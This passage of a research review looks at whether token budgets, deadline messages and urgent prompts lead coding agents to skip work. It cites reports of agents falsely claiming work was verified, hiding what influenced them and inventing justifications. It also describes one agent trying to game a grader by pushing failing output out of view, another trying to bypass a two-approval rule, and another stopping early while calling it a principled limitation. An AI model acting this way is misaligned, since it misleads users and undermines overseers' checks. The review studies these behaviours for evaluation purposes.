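
These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens if a developer removes the budget notice and changes nothing else.

| Explanation | Unsupported time claims | Skipped tests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mistook tokens for time | Fewer | Fewer |
| The agent repeated a stock phrase | About as many | About as many |
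| The agent justified a choice after the fact | Fewer, perhaps with other excuses in their place | About as many |

The notice caused the missing work only if the agent misread it. If the agent cited the notice afterward to justify skipping the tests, removing the notice would make its messages look better, but it still wouldn't run the tests. A developer who tracks only the excuses could then think the problem was fixed.

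Asking an agent why it took a shortcut, or reading its thinking text, won't reliably show whether a time limit was the cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well reasoning text reveals a known influence. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hinted answer was wrong, the models often argued for it without acknowledging that they had used the hint.

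In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model in environments that rewarded it for choosing a hinted wrong answer. The model learned to choose that answer on more than 99% of the questions. In five of the six environments, it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of its answers.

These results concern models that are now well over a year old, and they measure a somewhat different error. Chen and colleagues counted cases where a model left out something that influenced it, whereas an unsupported time claim cites something that may not have influenced the model. Such omissions make it more plausible that agents also make unsupported time claims, since an agent that hides its real reason often has to offer another, but the rate of omissions can't be taken as the rate of unsupported time claims.

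Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues came closer to measuring invented justifications in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and argued plausibly each time, so at least one argument had to be a justification for an answer the model already favoured. By the researchers' measure, this happened with 13% of the question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on. Although this strong reasoning model seldom invented justifications on simple factual questions, it hid its use of a hint three times out of four. How far its reasons can be trusted seems to depend heavily on whether something in the situation pulls it towards a particular answer. For an agent in the middle of a tedious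 task, finishing early may be such a pull.

Anthropic reports that "visibly unfaithful" thinking fell by more than half from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. It defines unfaithful thinking as reasoning text that would come as an important surprise to someone who had seen only the model's visible output. This measure can detect an agent that knows the real reason for a shortcut and gives the user a different one, but an agent that writes "I'm short of time" in its thinking and repeats it to the user would pass, even if the claim were false.

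Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a case in which the model's thinking conflicted with its answer. During training, the model was asked to price three water heaters from online catalogs and reply with only a dollar figure, but it had no tools for looking anything up. In its thinking, it called its numbers "pure speculation" and tried totals of $8,200, $8,700 and $7,497, then answered "$8,400.00" with no caveat. Anyone reading the thinking would have seen immediately that the figure was a guess. The user's formatting instruction might explain the missing caveat, but an agent that can't do the task as specified should break the format and say so.

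Other justifications appear in the model's thinking, but that doesn't make them more convincing. Sonnet 5 once overwrote a collaborator's code fix after reasoning that the commits weren't "real". In another case, the system prompt forbade "arbitrary" use of a Python command, and the model took this to mean that some uses were allowed. Anthropic treats both justifications as rationalizations for overstepping, and a remark about time constraints could be one too.

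There is a little evidence from inside the model, which is more informative than the model's text. Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to compare a draft of the Opus 4.8 alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. Anthropic printed the review and called it broadly reasonable. According to the review, one pattern prominent in those discussions was that Opus 4.8 would stop early and present this as "a principled limitation", while evidence from its internal activity suggested that it was aware of taking a shortcut. This favours justification after the fact over honest misreading, but it comes from one sentence in a model-written review. The sentence gives no experimental design or numbers and doesn't mention token budgets.

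An injected message can also lead to a shortcut unrelated to scarcity. In a case from Opus 4.8's internal use, the harness contained a second language model meant to keep the agent from finishing too soon. If the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript showed failing tests, the harness inserted a message that the goal wasn't yet met and the agent should keep going. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the message and decided that the grader was wrong because some of the failing tests weren't representative of its solution. It then planned to avoid the word "failed" and to print enough passing output to push the earlier failures out of the last 400 kilobytes. Anthropic classes such attempts to get around a grader as very rare. The agent's reasoning was candid, and its account of why it took the shortcut is probably accurate.

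A shortcut taken under a real deadline isn't necessarily caused by it. In one example from the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, a user told Claude that it was "ultra important today" for the project's automated checks to pass, and asked for help merging code. Commits written by an agent needed two human approvals. Claude tried to recommit the work under the user's name so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check blocked the attempt. Anthropic explains that Claude was following an instruction it had written into its own memory files earlier, to always list the human as the author. The user's urgency may have made Claude more likely to use this workaround, but the idea predated the request.

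### How often agents cut corners in ordinary sessions

A developer needs to know how common shortcuts are in general before blaming a notice for one. The best figures come from a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5. Anthropic used Claude to search the transcripts for clear problems and mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, then grouped the results.

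| Problem | Cases in 886 uses | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction, format rule or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented key details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In one of the 41 guesses, Claude was monitoring a production release and told the user that there was "no error signal at all" after checking for only one kind of error, while about 77,000 errors of another kind accumulated under different names. In one of the 16 false reports, a user asked Claude to rebuild a revenue report. Claude ran several offline checks but never ran the report itself, then said the change was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the report straight away, and it failed.

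Both fit the definition of a shortcut. The agent skipped a check that would have been cheap and valuable, no shortage prevented it, and it hid the omission behind a confident statement. Had a token counter been ticking in the background, either could have become an anecdote about token budgets. (Anthropic doesn't report whether the harness showed a counter in these sessions. Mythos 5 isn't among the models that receive Anthropic's automatic token tags.)

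The true rates could well be higher, because these are only the problems that Claude recognized in transcripts of its own work, and a false report that nobody contradicts is hard to spot. Another example in the same card suggests this too, and it comes from one of a few sessions of roughly median value that Anthropic picked to illustrate typical use. Claude described a code change as "verified by tonight's run" although the code had changed since that run, and the user had to push it to test the final version. Anthropic still counts the session as largely successful.

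Anthropic drew its examples for Opus 4.8 from about 5,600 sessions but does not report how often such behavior occurred. One user repeatedly asked Claude to watch a set of code changes until their automated checks passed. The helper agents Claude started kept exiting silently, while Claude kept reporting that it was watching. After being corrected, it wrote itself a rule about this, then broke the rule several times. In another session, a three-day one, the user wanted a scan run in order to check the billing record it produced. Claude got the scan working after a long series of technical problems and reported success, but never looked at the billing record. Claude seems to have lost track of the goal rather than tried to save effort, but the user's task was left unfinished, as it would have been after a deliberate shortcut.

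Stopping too soon can also hurt an agent's performance even when it reports nothing false. In a test where models try to speed up the training of a small language model, Opus 4.8 averaged a 33-fold speedup, compared with 51-fold for the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and judged the result sufficient. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so it could often have done better. Anthropic didn't attribute the gap to a shortage of time or tokens.

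Rates vary much more in short, artificial tests. In one, Anthropic gave models the record of a coding session with failing tests, missing features or unapproved design decisions, and asked for a summary of the work. Sometimes the request included praise, such as "Looks like you did a great job!" Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problems 3.7% of the time, and Mythos Preview 27.6% of the time. Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, but the two figures differ by a factor of about 7.5. In another test, the models had to trace a value through misleading code. Opus 4.8 made no errors, while Opus 4.7 got a quarter of the questions wrong because it hadn't looked carefully enough.

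Differences this large can mislead anyone comparing logs over time. If a team switches models and adds a token counter in the same week, false reports may rise or fall several-fold for reasons unrelated to the counter. The perfect scores are also only limited reassurance. Anthropic describes these as toy evaluations with short contexts, which makes them less predictive of the long sessions where the failures are most likely.

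Later models have improved on some of these measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model is less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim that it has completed a task. Sonnet 5 likewise did better than Sonnet 4.6. These results come from an automated audit in which one model probes another in simulated scenarios and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. They don't measure the share of real sessions that contain a false report.

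Text in the prompt can also make a model less honest. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models when a system prompt told it to assert claims it knew were false and it judged them to be low-harm. This makes it more plausible that a budget notice could affect how honestly an agent reports its work, although a notice that only gives a token count contains no instruction to say anything false.

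Suppose a team runs 1,000 agent sessions a week and shows a token counter in all of them. At the Mythos 5 rate of 1.8%, about 18 sessions will contain a false report of finished or verified work, and all 18 will have a counter in their logs, even if the counter has no effect. If the counter doubled the rate, there would be about 36, and the team could not tell from the logs which reports the counter had caused. To measure the counter's effect, the team would need to know how often the same agent makes false reports on similar tasks without it.

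## Experiments that tell agents their token or spending budget

Several groups have run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a budget notice, and their findings seem to conflict. Budget notices had almost no effect on whether a model repaired short programs, and agents working on larger software tasks never mentioned the notices. Web-search agents did slightly better when told how many searches they had left.

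Most of these experiments measured whether the agent completed the task and how many tokens it used, so they offer only indirect evidence about complaints that agents skip checks and invent time limits.

### Program repair with a placebo

A budget notice is usually introduced together with the cap it describes, and it also adds a sentence to the prompt, which can change a model's output whatever the sentence says. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues separated these effects in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (November 2026), the best-controlled experiment so far. In each of its 5,835 runs, a model tried to repair a short Python program. The harness sent the model the faulty program, and the model replied with a complete corrected version. The harness then ran hidden tests, told the model only how many had passed, and let it try again, for at most ten turns.

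Nearly all the runs used a compressed ("quantized") version of qwen3-coder-30B, an open-weight coding model, on ordinary processors. The main comparison used 136 problems from HumanEvalFix, which contains short functions with human-written bugs. A smaller set of 18 problems came from QuixBugs, whose programs each have one bug.

The main cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Each call to the model counted the whole conversation so far plus the new reply toward the cap, and the harness blocked any call that might exceed it. The researchers compared five conditions, running each problem four times per condition, for 544 runs per condition. A run counted as resolved if one of the versions the model wrote passed every test.

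| Condition | Cap enforced? | Added sentence | Resolved | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Stated cap only | No | Budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Silent cap | Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Placebo | Yes | Unrelated | 60.7% | 602 |
| Announced cap | Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 609 |

The budget sentence gave the total and stated that input and output tokens both counted toward it. The placebo was a neutral sentence of similar length that described the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations".

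Telling the model about its cap raised the share of runs it resolved by 4.4 percentage points over a silent cap (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1). A placebo, an irrelevant remark with no budget information, raised it by 7.2 points (4.0 to 10.5). The model succeeded in 291 runs with the silent cap, 315 with the announced cap and 330 with the placebo. Without the placebo condition, disclosure would look useful, and a team would probably add the announcement to its prompts.

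Nabi and colleagues chose their primary comparison, an announced cap against a placebo, before collecting the main data. The difference was −2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −6.2 to +0.7. On these tasks, telling the model its budget had no sizeable benefit and may have done modest harm. The researchers call the two conditions equivalent because they had set 10 points as the smallest difference of interest. That margin is generous, since the interval includes a loss of about 6 points, and a team repairing 1,000 functions a week would care about losing 60 of them.

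It is unclear why the unrelated sentence helped. The researchers think that adding a sentence on any topic shifts the model's output. However, they tested only one placebo wording in the main comparison, and its mention of an evaluation might itself have affected the model. If that placebo was unusually effective, the comparison would make the budget sentence look worse than it is.

The researchers ran several follow-ups to look for a benefit that the main comparison might have missed. On the small QuixBugs set, announcing a tight cap of about one attempt had seemed to help by 7.4 points, so they repeated the test on the larger set with 408 runs per condition. The benefit disappeared there, as the model resolved 57.4% of runs whether the cap was silent or announced. It resolved 61.5% with the placebo. The difference between the announced cap and the placebo was −4.2 points (−8.1 to −0.2),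 an interval that barely excludes zero and isn't corrected for the number of comparisons.

A countdown did no better than the single sentence. The model resolved 58.0% of runs when the harness gave the remaining balance at every turn, and 58.7% when the harness inserted a neutral line instead. With 138 runs in each condition, the difference is one run. The model resolved 56.5% when told to plan its work and stay within the budget, and 54.3% when warned that the attempt would end if it went over. These groups are too small to rank the wordings.

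Agents told about a cap that nothing enforced scored 2.9 points above the baseline (0.7 to 5.1) and used slightly fewer tokens. The experiment had no placebo sentence that left out the cap, so this could be the same benefit that comes from adding any sentence.

Enforcing the budget had by far the largest effect. The silent cap lowered the resolution rate by 20 points but reduced the tokens used per resolved run from 13,720 to 1,179. Much of that reduction came from stopping runs that would have failed anyway. In the baseline, 136 of the 544 runs continued until they hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and only 144 runs failed. Most of the baseline's tokens therefore went to problems the model didn't solve.

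The second model, the much smaller qwen3-4B, resolved 11.1% of its uncapped runs and none of its 108 capped runs. These results can't show whether knowing about the cap matters, so the finding on disclosure applies only to the first model.

The near-zero result is good evidence about whether this model repairs a short function, but not about whether it stops early or takes shortcuts. In the three capped conditions of the main comparison, every failed run ended at the cap (253, 214 and 229 runs), so no agent gave up with budget left. The harness hardly allowed it to, since a run continued until the code passed, the budget or the turns ran out, or the model had sent three replies without code. The model couldn't skip the tests either, because the harness ran them, and nobody examined the replies for false reasons.

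The researchers had planned to test a frontier model on issues from whole repositories but had no money for cloud computing. An agent has little to plan when it gets two attempts at a short function. In a repository, it has to decide how many files to read and how much to test, and knowing the budget could affect those decisions.

### A spending counter on real software issues

Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026) used tasks closer to ordinary work, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects. Its main agent was GPT-5.4 in mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. A live counter in the agent's prompt included a warning that exceeding the 50,000-token budget would stop the run and fail the task.

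No agent mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages from several families of models. According to Ramp Labs, success rates, average spending and the number of steps didn't change meaningfully either. The researchers then told the agent that its grade would fall with every token it used, again with no visible effect. Finally, they gave it a `request_more_budget` tool, which it never called in over 5,000 steps.

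The unused tool is striking only if the agents expected to fail at 50,000 tokens, because an agent that expects to finish in time has no reason to ask for more. Ramp Labs doesn't report how many of these runs came close to the limit. The experiment also had no placebo. Ramp Labs gives no success rates or spending figures for the counter, so readers can't tell how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

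The agents never mentioned the budget, but their unchanged spending is stronger evidence that the counter had no effect, because Chen and colleagues found that models can use a hint without mentioning it. An effect the agents didn't mention should still have changed how much they spent or how many steps they took.

Ramp Labs then forced the agent to decide. When a run reached its limit, the agent had to choose between a larger budget and stopping. It took the larger budget 97% of the time when that was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the options neutrally. The same model that had ignored a counter for thousands of steps was sensitive to the wording of a direct question about it. (Choosing more budget isn't necessarily poor judgment, because stopping meant failing the task.)

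In a further test, a separate model decided whether a paused run should get more tokens. The test used 100 runs that had reached the limit, half of which would go on to succeed. Approving a run scored one point if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, while denying it always scored half a point. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic made the better choice between 49% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When given each run's true probability of success, all six chose correctly every time, so their difficulty was in judging from the state of the work whether a run was likely to succeed.

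The accuracy figures in Ramp Labs' table imply that four of the six approved only 53% to 59% of the runs, although Ramp Labs describes those four as approving in almost every case. Prompt text had a large effect here too, as the accuracy of GPT-5.4 Mini fell to 6% when the prompt included wrong advice from "a colleague".

Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it benefits from the conclusion that agents need outside spending controls. The conclusion may still be right, but Ramp's commercial interest is a reason to want the missing figures.

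### A test of Claude with mostly hidden limits

Anthropic's research on "desperation" signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted an independent blogger to test the model in *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* The blogger sent it 250 requests, at a cost of about $20, and reported that it silently degraded its work 20 to 44% of the time under pressure and never did so without pressure.

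The test covered five tasks: fixing bugs, renaming functions across 13 files, answering questions from documents, planning and writing a function, and writing three functions from a specification. A program judged whether each reply was correct by checking for required patterns. A wrong reply counted as silent degradation if it contained no stress words, such as "sorry", "rushed" or "running low".

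The 44% headline rate comes from requests in which the provider's software cut off replies at 250 tokens, a limit Claude didn't know about. The software cut off 82% of the replies in this condition. Claude answered 56% of all the requests in this condition correctly, so the 44% counts every wrong reply. The blogger recorded the cut-offs separately and explained that Claude couldn't have planned for them, but still included the cut-off replies in the headline rate. A reply that is cut off in the middle of a function can't end with a warning that it is incomplete. The undisclosed limit mostly explains these failures, so they are little evidence of what Claude chose to do.

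The 20% comes from a different test, in which the blogger put 15 or 25 prewritten exchanges about coding before the task and never mentioned a budget. Claude still got four of the five tasks right every time. On the fifth, writing functions from a specification, it succeeded in 10% of the runs after 15 exchanges and in none after 25, so the 20% reflects one task in five failing every time.

In these failures, Claude often wrote its test cases as prose instead of runnable code and didn't mention the change. Unlike a cut-off reply, this was the model's own behavior, and it could be a shortcut. But it followed a long conversation, not a budget notice, and Claude may have imitated the style of the prewritten exchanges.

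Claude received a budget notice in only one condition. The notice set a limit of about 500 tokens for the reply and included a request to be efficient, but nothing enforced the limit. All 50 replies were correct, as they were in the control condition, so the silent degradation rate was zero.

On the planning task, however, Claude's plan was 35% shorter relative to its code than in the control condition. The notice, or the request for efficiency that came with it, reduced the planning without affecting the score. Claude scored 100% in the control condition, so the tasks were too easy to show whether less planning would hurt on harder work.

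### When knowing the budget helps

Some agents stop early because they don't know how much budget they have. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Google, tested this on web-search agents in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. They gave each agent a fixed number of searches and page visits. Some agents also got a "Budget Tracker", which showed how many they had used and how many remained after every tool result.

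The tracker improved accuracy for all three models on all three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. The budget applies separately to searches and page visits.

| Agent | Budget | Accuracy | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
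| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that the agent with the tracker matched the accuracy of an agent with ten times its budget at 31% lower cost. The comparison between the two agents with a budget of 10 is more relevant to early stopping. The agent with the tracker opened nearly twice as many pages as the one without it and cost about 31% more. Knowing its balance led it to do more work, whereas users of coding agents complain that it makes agents do less. Without the tracker, an agent allowed 100 searches used about 14 on average, then stopped because it judged its answer good enough or was stuck.

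Besides giving numbers, the tracker began with advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels, and every update told the agent to "make the best use of the available resources". That instruction alone might encourage an agent to keep searching. The experiment had no placebo, and its gains are smaller than the 7.2 points that an irrelevant sentence produced in the program-repair experiment. Still, they are unlikely to be luck, because all nine comparisons showed an improvement.

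A larger benefit appeared when agents could use the information to manage their own context. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) introduces VISTA, a harness that divides the conversation into blocks. The agent can archive a block to free space and read it back later. A dashboard shows each block's size and age, along with the number of tokens left.

On 75 long tasks with a limit of 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash solved 38 with the full system. With the same archiving tools but no dashboard, it solved 28 and used nearly twice as many tokens. It also archived blocks 255 times and read them back only 57 times. With the dashboard, it archived blocks 69 times and read them back 105 times. Without the sizes shown on the dashboard, the model apparently cleared space almost at random. Rewording the archiving instructions or laying out the same information differently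 changed the score by only a point or two, so the benefit probably came from the information rather than the extra text.

Xu and colleagues also asked four models to estimate the size of their own transcripts. The median error ranged from 43% to 84% and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition had found that this model misjudged how much room it had left. With the dashboard, the error fell to zero because the models only had to read the number. But the dashboard contains other information too, so the 10 extra tasks can't be attributed to showing the remaining budget alone.

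Newer models may need less help managing their context. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) let seven models decide when to summarize their own history without showing them a budget. In long sessions mixing coding exercises with other work, Claude Opus 5.5 summarized three or four times per session, and most of the strongest models managed their context without a significant drop in score. Two of the seven never summarized. The models did have written guidance, and the harness reminded them to review old tool results after every 25 batches of tool calls or 20,000 new tokens, which gave them a hint of how much text had built up.

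### Reconciling the results

A budget notice is more likely to matter when the agent can use it to make a decision. A search agent decides whether to open another page, and an agent in VISTA decides which block to archive. The program-repair model had almost nothing to decide, because each turn required another complete version of the same short function. This could explain why the notice helped the search and VISTA agents but not the program-repair model.

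This explanation doesn't fit the Ramp Labs result, where GPT-5.4 had many decisions to make in a real repository, such as which files to read and whether to run more tests, and still ignored the counter. One difference is that the search agents also got advice on what to do at each budget level, while GPT-5.4 got a balance and a threat of failure.

To act on its remaining budget, an agent also has to estimate how much of it the rest of the task will use, and agents do this badly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed each run and asked the model that produced it, at each step, how many more tokens it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. On SWE-bench, the true figure fell inside Claude Opus 4.7's range 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant did best at 44%, and Qwen3-235B scored 6.5%.

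In all four environments that Lin and colleagues tested, every model underestimated the budget it still needed more often than it overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. An agent this optimistic would treat "38,569 remaining" as plenty and carry on as before, which fits what Ramp Labs saw. Such optimism fits much less well with agents that stop early, apparently for lack of room. Those agents must either estimate differently in very long sessions or stop for some other reason.

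Agents given the same assignment can run out of budget or stop too early. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable software. Some agents used up a budget of about 5 million tokens before delivering anything. Another submitted a partial file with 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. That agent wasn't short of tokens, but it could have stopped because it mistakenly believed it was.

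The most important difference between the experiments is probably how the model was trained. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told two small Qwen3.5 models their total and remaining budget at every step. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. As released, the models often overspent. With a token budget, the larger one stayed within the limit less than half the time.

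When the researchers then trained copies of the models with rewards only for success on the task, the agents solved more tasks but spent about the same regardless of the budget in the prompt. When the training penalized overspending, the budget in the prompt began to affect the agents' behavior. These agents performed about 1.9 operations per step when given only 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when given 32. They also adapted to budgets they had not seen in training.

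One version of the training gave an agent −1 for any overspending, even if it solved the task, so failing within the budget scored better than succeeding slightly over it. These agents generally kept to their budgets best, but at a given budget their success rate averaged 6.0 points below the best method's. The gap was 3.3 points for a milder version that gave overspenders zero. Lamb and colleagues conjecture that the harsh penalty made agents hesitant near the limit. If they are right, a developer could accidentally train a model to stop early when it sees a low balance. The researchers cite Kimi K3 and a recent DeepSeek model as examples of models trained with penalties for excess length or cost.

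With different training, GPT-5.4 could ignore a token counter while a Claude model trained to use its token count reacts to one. In June 2026, Anthropic warned developers that Claude could refuse a task, cut it down aggressively or stop early with a partial result if the task budget was clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task that takes hours. It also warned that Claude would wrap up too soon if a bookkeeping mistake in the developer's code made the countdown fall too fast.

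According to these warnings, models respond strongly to budget text, but Anthropic did not publish how often this happens. Anthropic had removed both warnings from the page by November 2026, possibly because newer models handle small budgets better, or possibly just to shorten the text.

Models given the same budget information behave differently. In Zhou, Shi and colleagues' *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026), agents entered programming contests in which every token and local test used up credits, and they saw their balance each turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted many problems and tolerated wrong answers. GPT-5-Codex attempted only problems it was confident about and usually scored lower, although its best runs suggest it could have scored higher. The researchers didn't run the contests without a credit limit, so GPT-5-Codex may be just as cautious without one. An average over several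 models could still hide opposite reactions to the same notice.

Much of the remaining disagreement may come from which outcomes the experiments measured. A notice can change how an agent works without changing how often it succeeds, as the shorter plans in the blogger's test suggest. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) found much larger differences of this kind in an experiment on prompt wording. Asking a model to develop several approaches and implement the best one multiplied its reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4, while success stayed about the same (96.5% without the request and 95.2% with it).

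Weinberger and Hozez also tested an instruction closer to a budget notice, which limited the scope, asked for the smallest sufficient change and told the agent when to stop. On clearly specified tasks, agents given this instruction diagnosed the problem and checked their work as thoroughly as before. On one ambiguous task, they failed the hidden tests in three of five runs, compared with none of five without the instruction. Weinberger and Hozez attribute the failures to the agents not reading a requirements file in the repository. Five runs are too few to rule out chance, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a budget notice might do damage on tasks where a seemingly optional check turns out to be essential.

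HumanEvalFix has no such optional checks, since the harness supplies everything the model needs and runs the tests itself. So the program-repair result and the complaints about skipped work can both be right. The experiments above don't cover the situation where Anthropic reports the problem most clearly, which is when a Claude model is late in a very long session with a visible countdown. The program-repair runs lasted at most ten turns, and the Ramp Labs agents had a budget equal to 5% of a million-token context window.

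## Experiments with deadlines and urgent wording

A budget notice such as "38,569 remaining" gives an agent the number of tokens left, and the agent has to work out what to do. A deadline message such as "customer demo tomorrow morning, we need this today" gives the time limit and the reason it matters, and often implies what to sacrifice. A human developer who received it might leave out some tests or an awkward edge case and assume the sender would approve.

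An agent usually can't check a deadline. Given a message about a demo tomorrow morning, an agent without a clock can't calculate how much time is left, and nothing in the code shows whether the demo exists or could be rescheduled.

### Urgent prompts and code quality

The experiments closest to everyday use come from a pseudonymous blogger who works with Claude Code. In *Claude Code in a Crunch* (subaud, 2026), Claude agents wrote three small programs from specifications with six or seven required features each: a URL shortener, a Markdown table parser, and a rate limiter, which restricts how often a client can send requests. For each program, the blogger told one agent "Take your time. There's no rush. Build it well." and told another that the work was urgent, that a customer demo was due the next morning and that time was limited. The blogger ran everything twice, and a separate agent scored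 each pair out of ten without knowing which prompt had produced which program.

The unhurried versions scored higher every time, by an average over the two runs of about 3 points on the URL shortener, 1.75 on the parser and 1 on the rate limiter. One urgent version of the parser lacked required support for table cells that continue on the next line, yet its agent reported "All 6 requirements implemented." One urgent version of the rate limiter lacked the `peek()` method, which the unhurried version had. In the second run, the urgent version included the method, but it could return outdated information when several requests arrived at once. Other bugs were less visible. For example, one URL shortener crashed on an unknown code instead of returning an empty result.

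subaud noticed that the bugs changed from run to run and concluded that urgency makes an agent skip something different each time. Ordinary variation between runs would look the same, though. The timings don't suggest haste either. In the second run, all three urgent agents took longer than their unhurried counterparts (300 seconds against 63 on the URL shortener). The agents had estimated that each program would take 25 to 45 minutes, so even by their own reckoning they had plenty of time before the next morning.

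A few days later the same blogger published a larger test, *Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency*. It used the same three programs and six wordings, with at least eight runs of each combination on Claude Sonnet. The Claude Opus runs covered only the parser, with four runs per wording. A reviewing agent compared six versions side by side, under neutral labels and in random order. The table gives the average scores out of ten.

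| Wording added to the task | Sonnet, URL shortener | Sonnet, parser | Sonnet, rate limiter | Opus, parser |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Take your time, no rush, build it well (control) | 7.39 | 7.60 | 7.75 | 8.25 |
| Urgent, customer demo tomorrow | 7.42 | 6.67 | 8.22 | 7.31 |
| Archived ticket, low priority | 7.31 | 7.22 | 7.72 | 7.56 |
| Exploratory, design discussion next week | 8.28 | 7.33 | 8.15 | 7.56 |
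| For a blog post | 8.06 | 7.12 | 7.88 | 7.69 |
| No deadline, take days, quality over speed | 8.25 | 7.78 | 8.28 | 7.94 |

The urgent prompt lowered scores on the parser by 0.93 points for Sonnet and 0.94 for Opus. It made no difference on the URL shortener, and the urgent versions of the rate limiter scored higher. The blogger suspects those agents left out complexity nobody had asked for. Across all three programs, scores averaged 7.44 with the urgent prompt and 7.59 with the control.

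The most striking result of the first experiment, a 3-point gap on the URL shortener, disappeared with more runs, and the gap on the rate limiter reversed. The first post doesn't name its model, so the two tests may have used different ones. But chance alone could explain the discrepancy, because the first experiment had only two runs per prompt.

The parser result has held up better, though neither post reports how much scores varied between runs. If scores typically varied by about one point, Sonnet's gap over ten runs would be about twice its standard error (the usual size of a chance difference), and Opus's gap over four runs would be about 1.3 times its standard error. Gaps of that size are enough to justify a proper replication on the parser, but not a general claim about deadlines and code.

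*Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency* also reports that anti-urgent wording helped Sonnet but did worse than neutral wording on Opus. The scores support the Opus claim, since all four anti-urgent prompts scored 0.31 to 0.69 points below the control, though still above the urgent prompt. On Sonnet, all four beat the urgent prompt on the parser, but only "take days" beat the control, although the post's text claims that three did. Averaged over the three programs, three of the four scored above the control on Sonnet.

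A bigger problem is that the control prompt isn't neutral. Its "Take your time" is anti-urgent, and its "Build it well" asks for quality. None of the six conditions gave the agent the task alone, so the test can't show whether Opus does worse with calming words than with none. It also can't show whether the urgent prompt lowered the parser's score by mentioning a deadline or by leaving out the request for quality. The one anti-urgent prompt that beat the control on Sonnet's parser also asked for quality.

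The follow-up is evidence against the idea that urgency makes agents leave out features in particular. Reviewers found the same kinds of bug under every wording, and none described a program as rushed. Agents rated their confidence at 8 to 10 out of 10 in every condition. They estimated that the work would take 8 to 15 minutes under the urgent prompt and 25 to 45 minutes under "take days", but it took roughly 100 to 200 seconds either way.

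In the first experiment, subaud also tried adding four project rules to the urgent prompt, including never to drop features or skip tests. With the rules, the URL shortener scored 7.75 and 8.75 in two runs, compared with 5.5 in both runs without them. This is weak evidence that the rules help, because the low scores didn't recur in the larger test.

*Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested threatening language on a much larger sample of about 180,000 programs and patches, generated by five open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. The neutral prompt only asked for a solution. The "pressure" prompt added that the model had no choice, that the user would be watching, and that there would be "some very negative consequences for you" if the work fell short of the highest standard.

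On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, the pressure prompt lowered correctness and produced more warnings from a security scanner. Both effects were small, at most 0.25 and 0.30 standard deviations. On the real software issues of SWE-bench Verified, it had no significant effect on either, though the patches got longer. (The statistical tests used one run per problem, prompt and model, or fewer than 70,000 of the 180,000 outputs.)

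Deaconu and colleagues describe this wording as urgent, but it contains no deadline. The prompt demanded quality, so the models couldn't have been trading quality for speed at the user's request. Hostile wording may simply resemble text that tends to come before worse code, which is close to the researchers' explanation. The models also answered in a single reply without tools, so they couldn't stop a task early or skip a test run.
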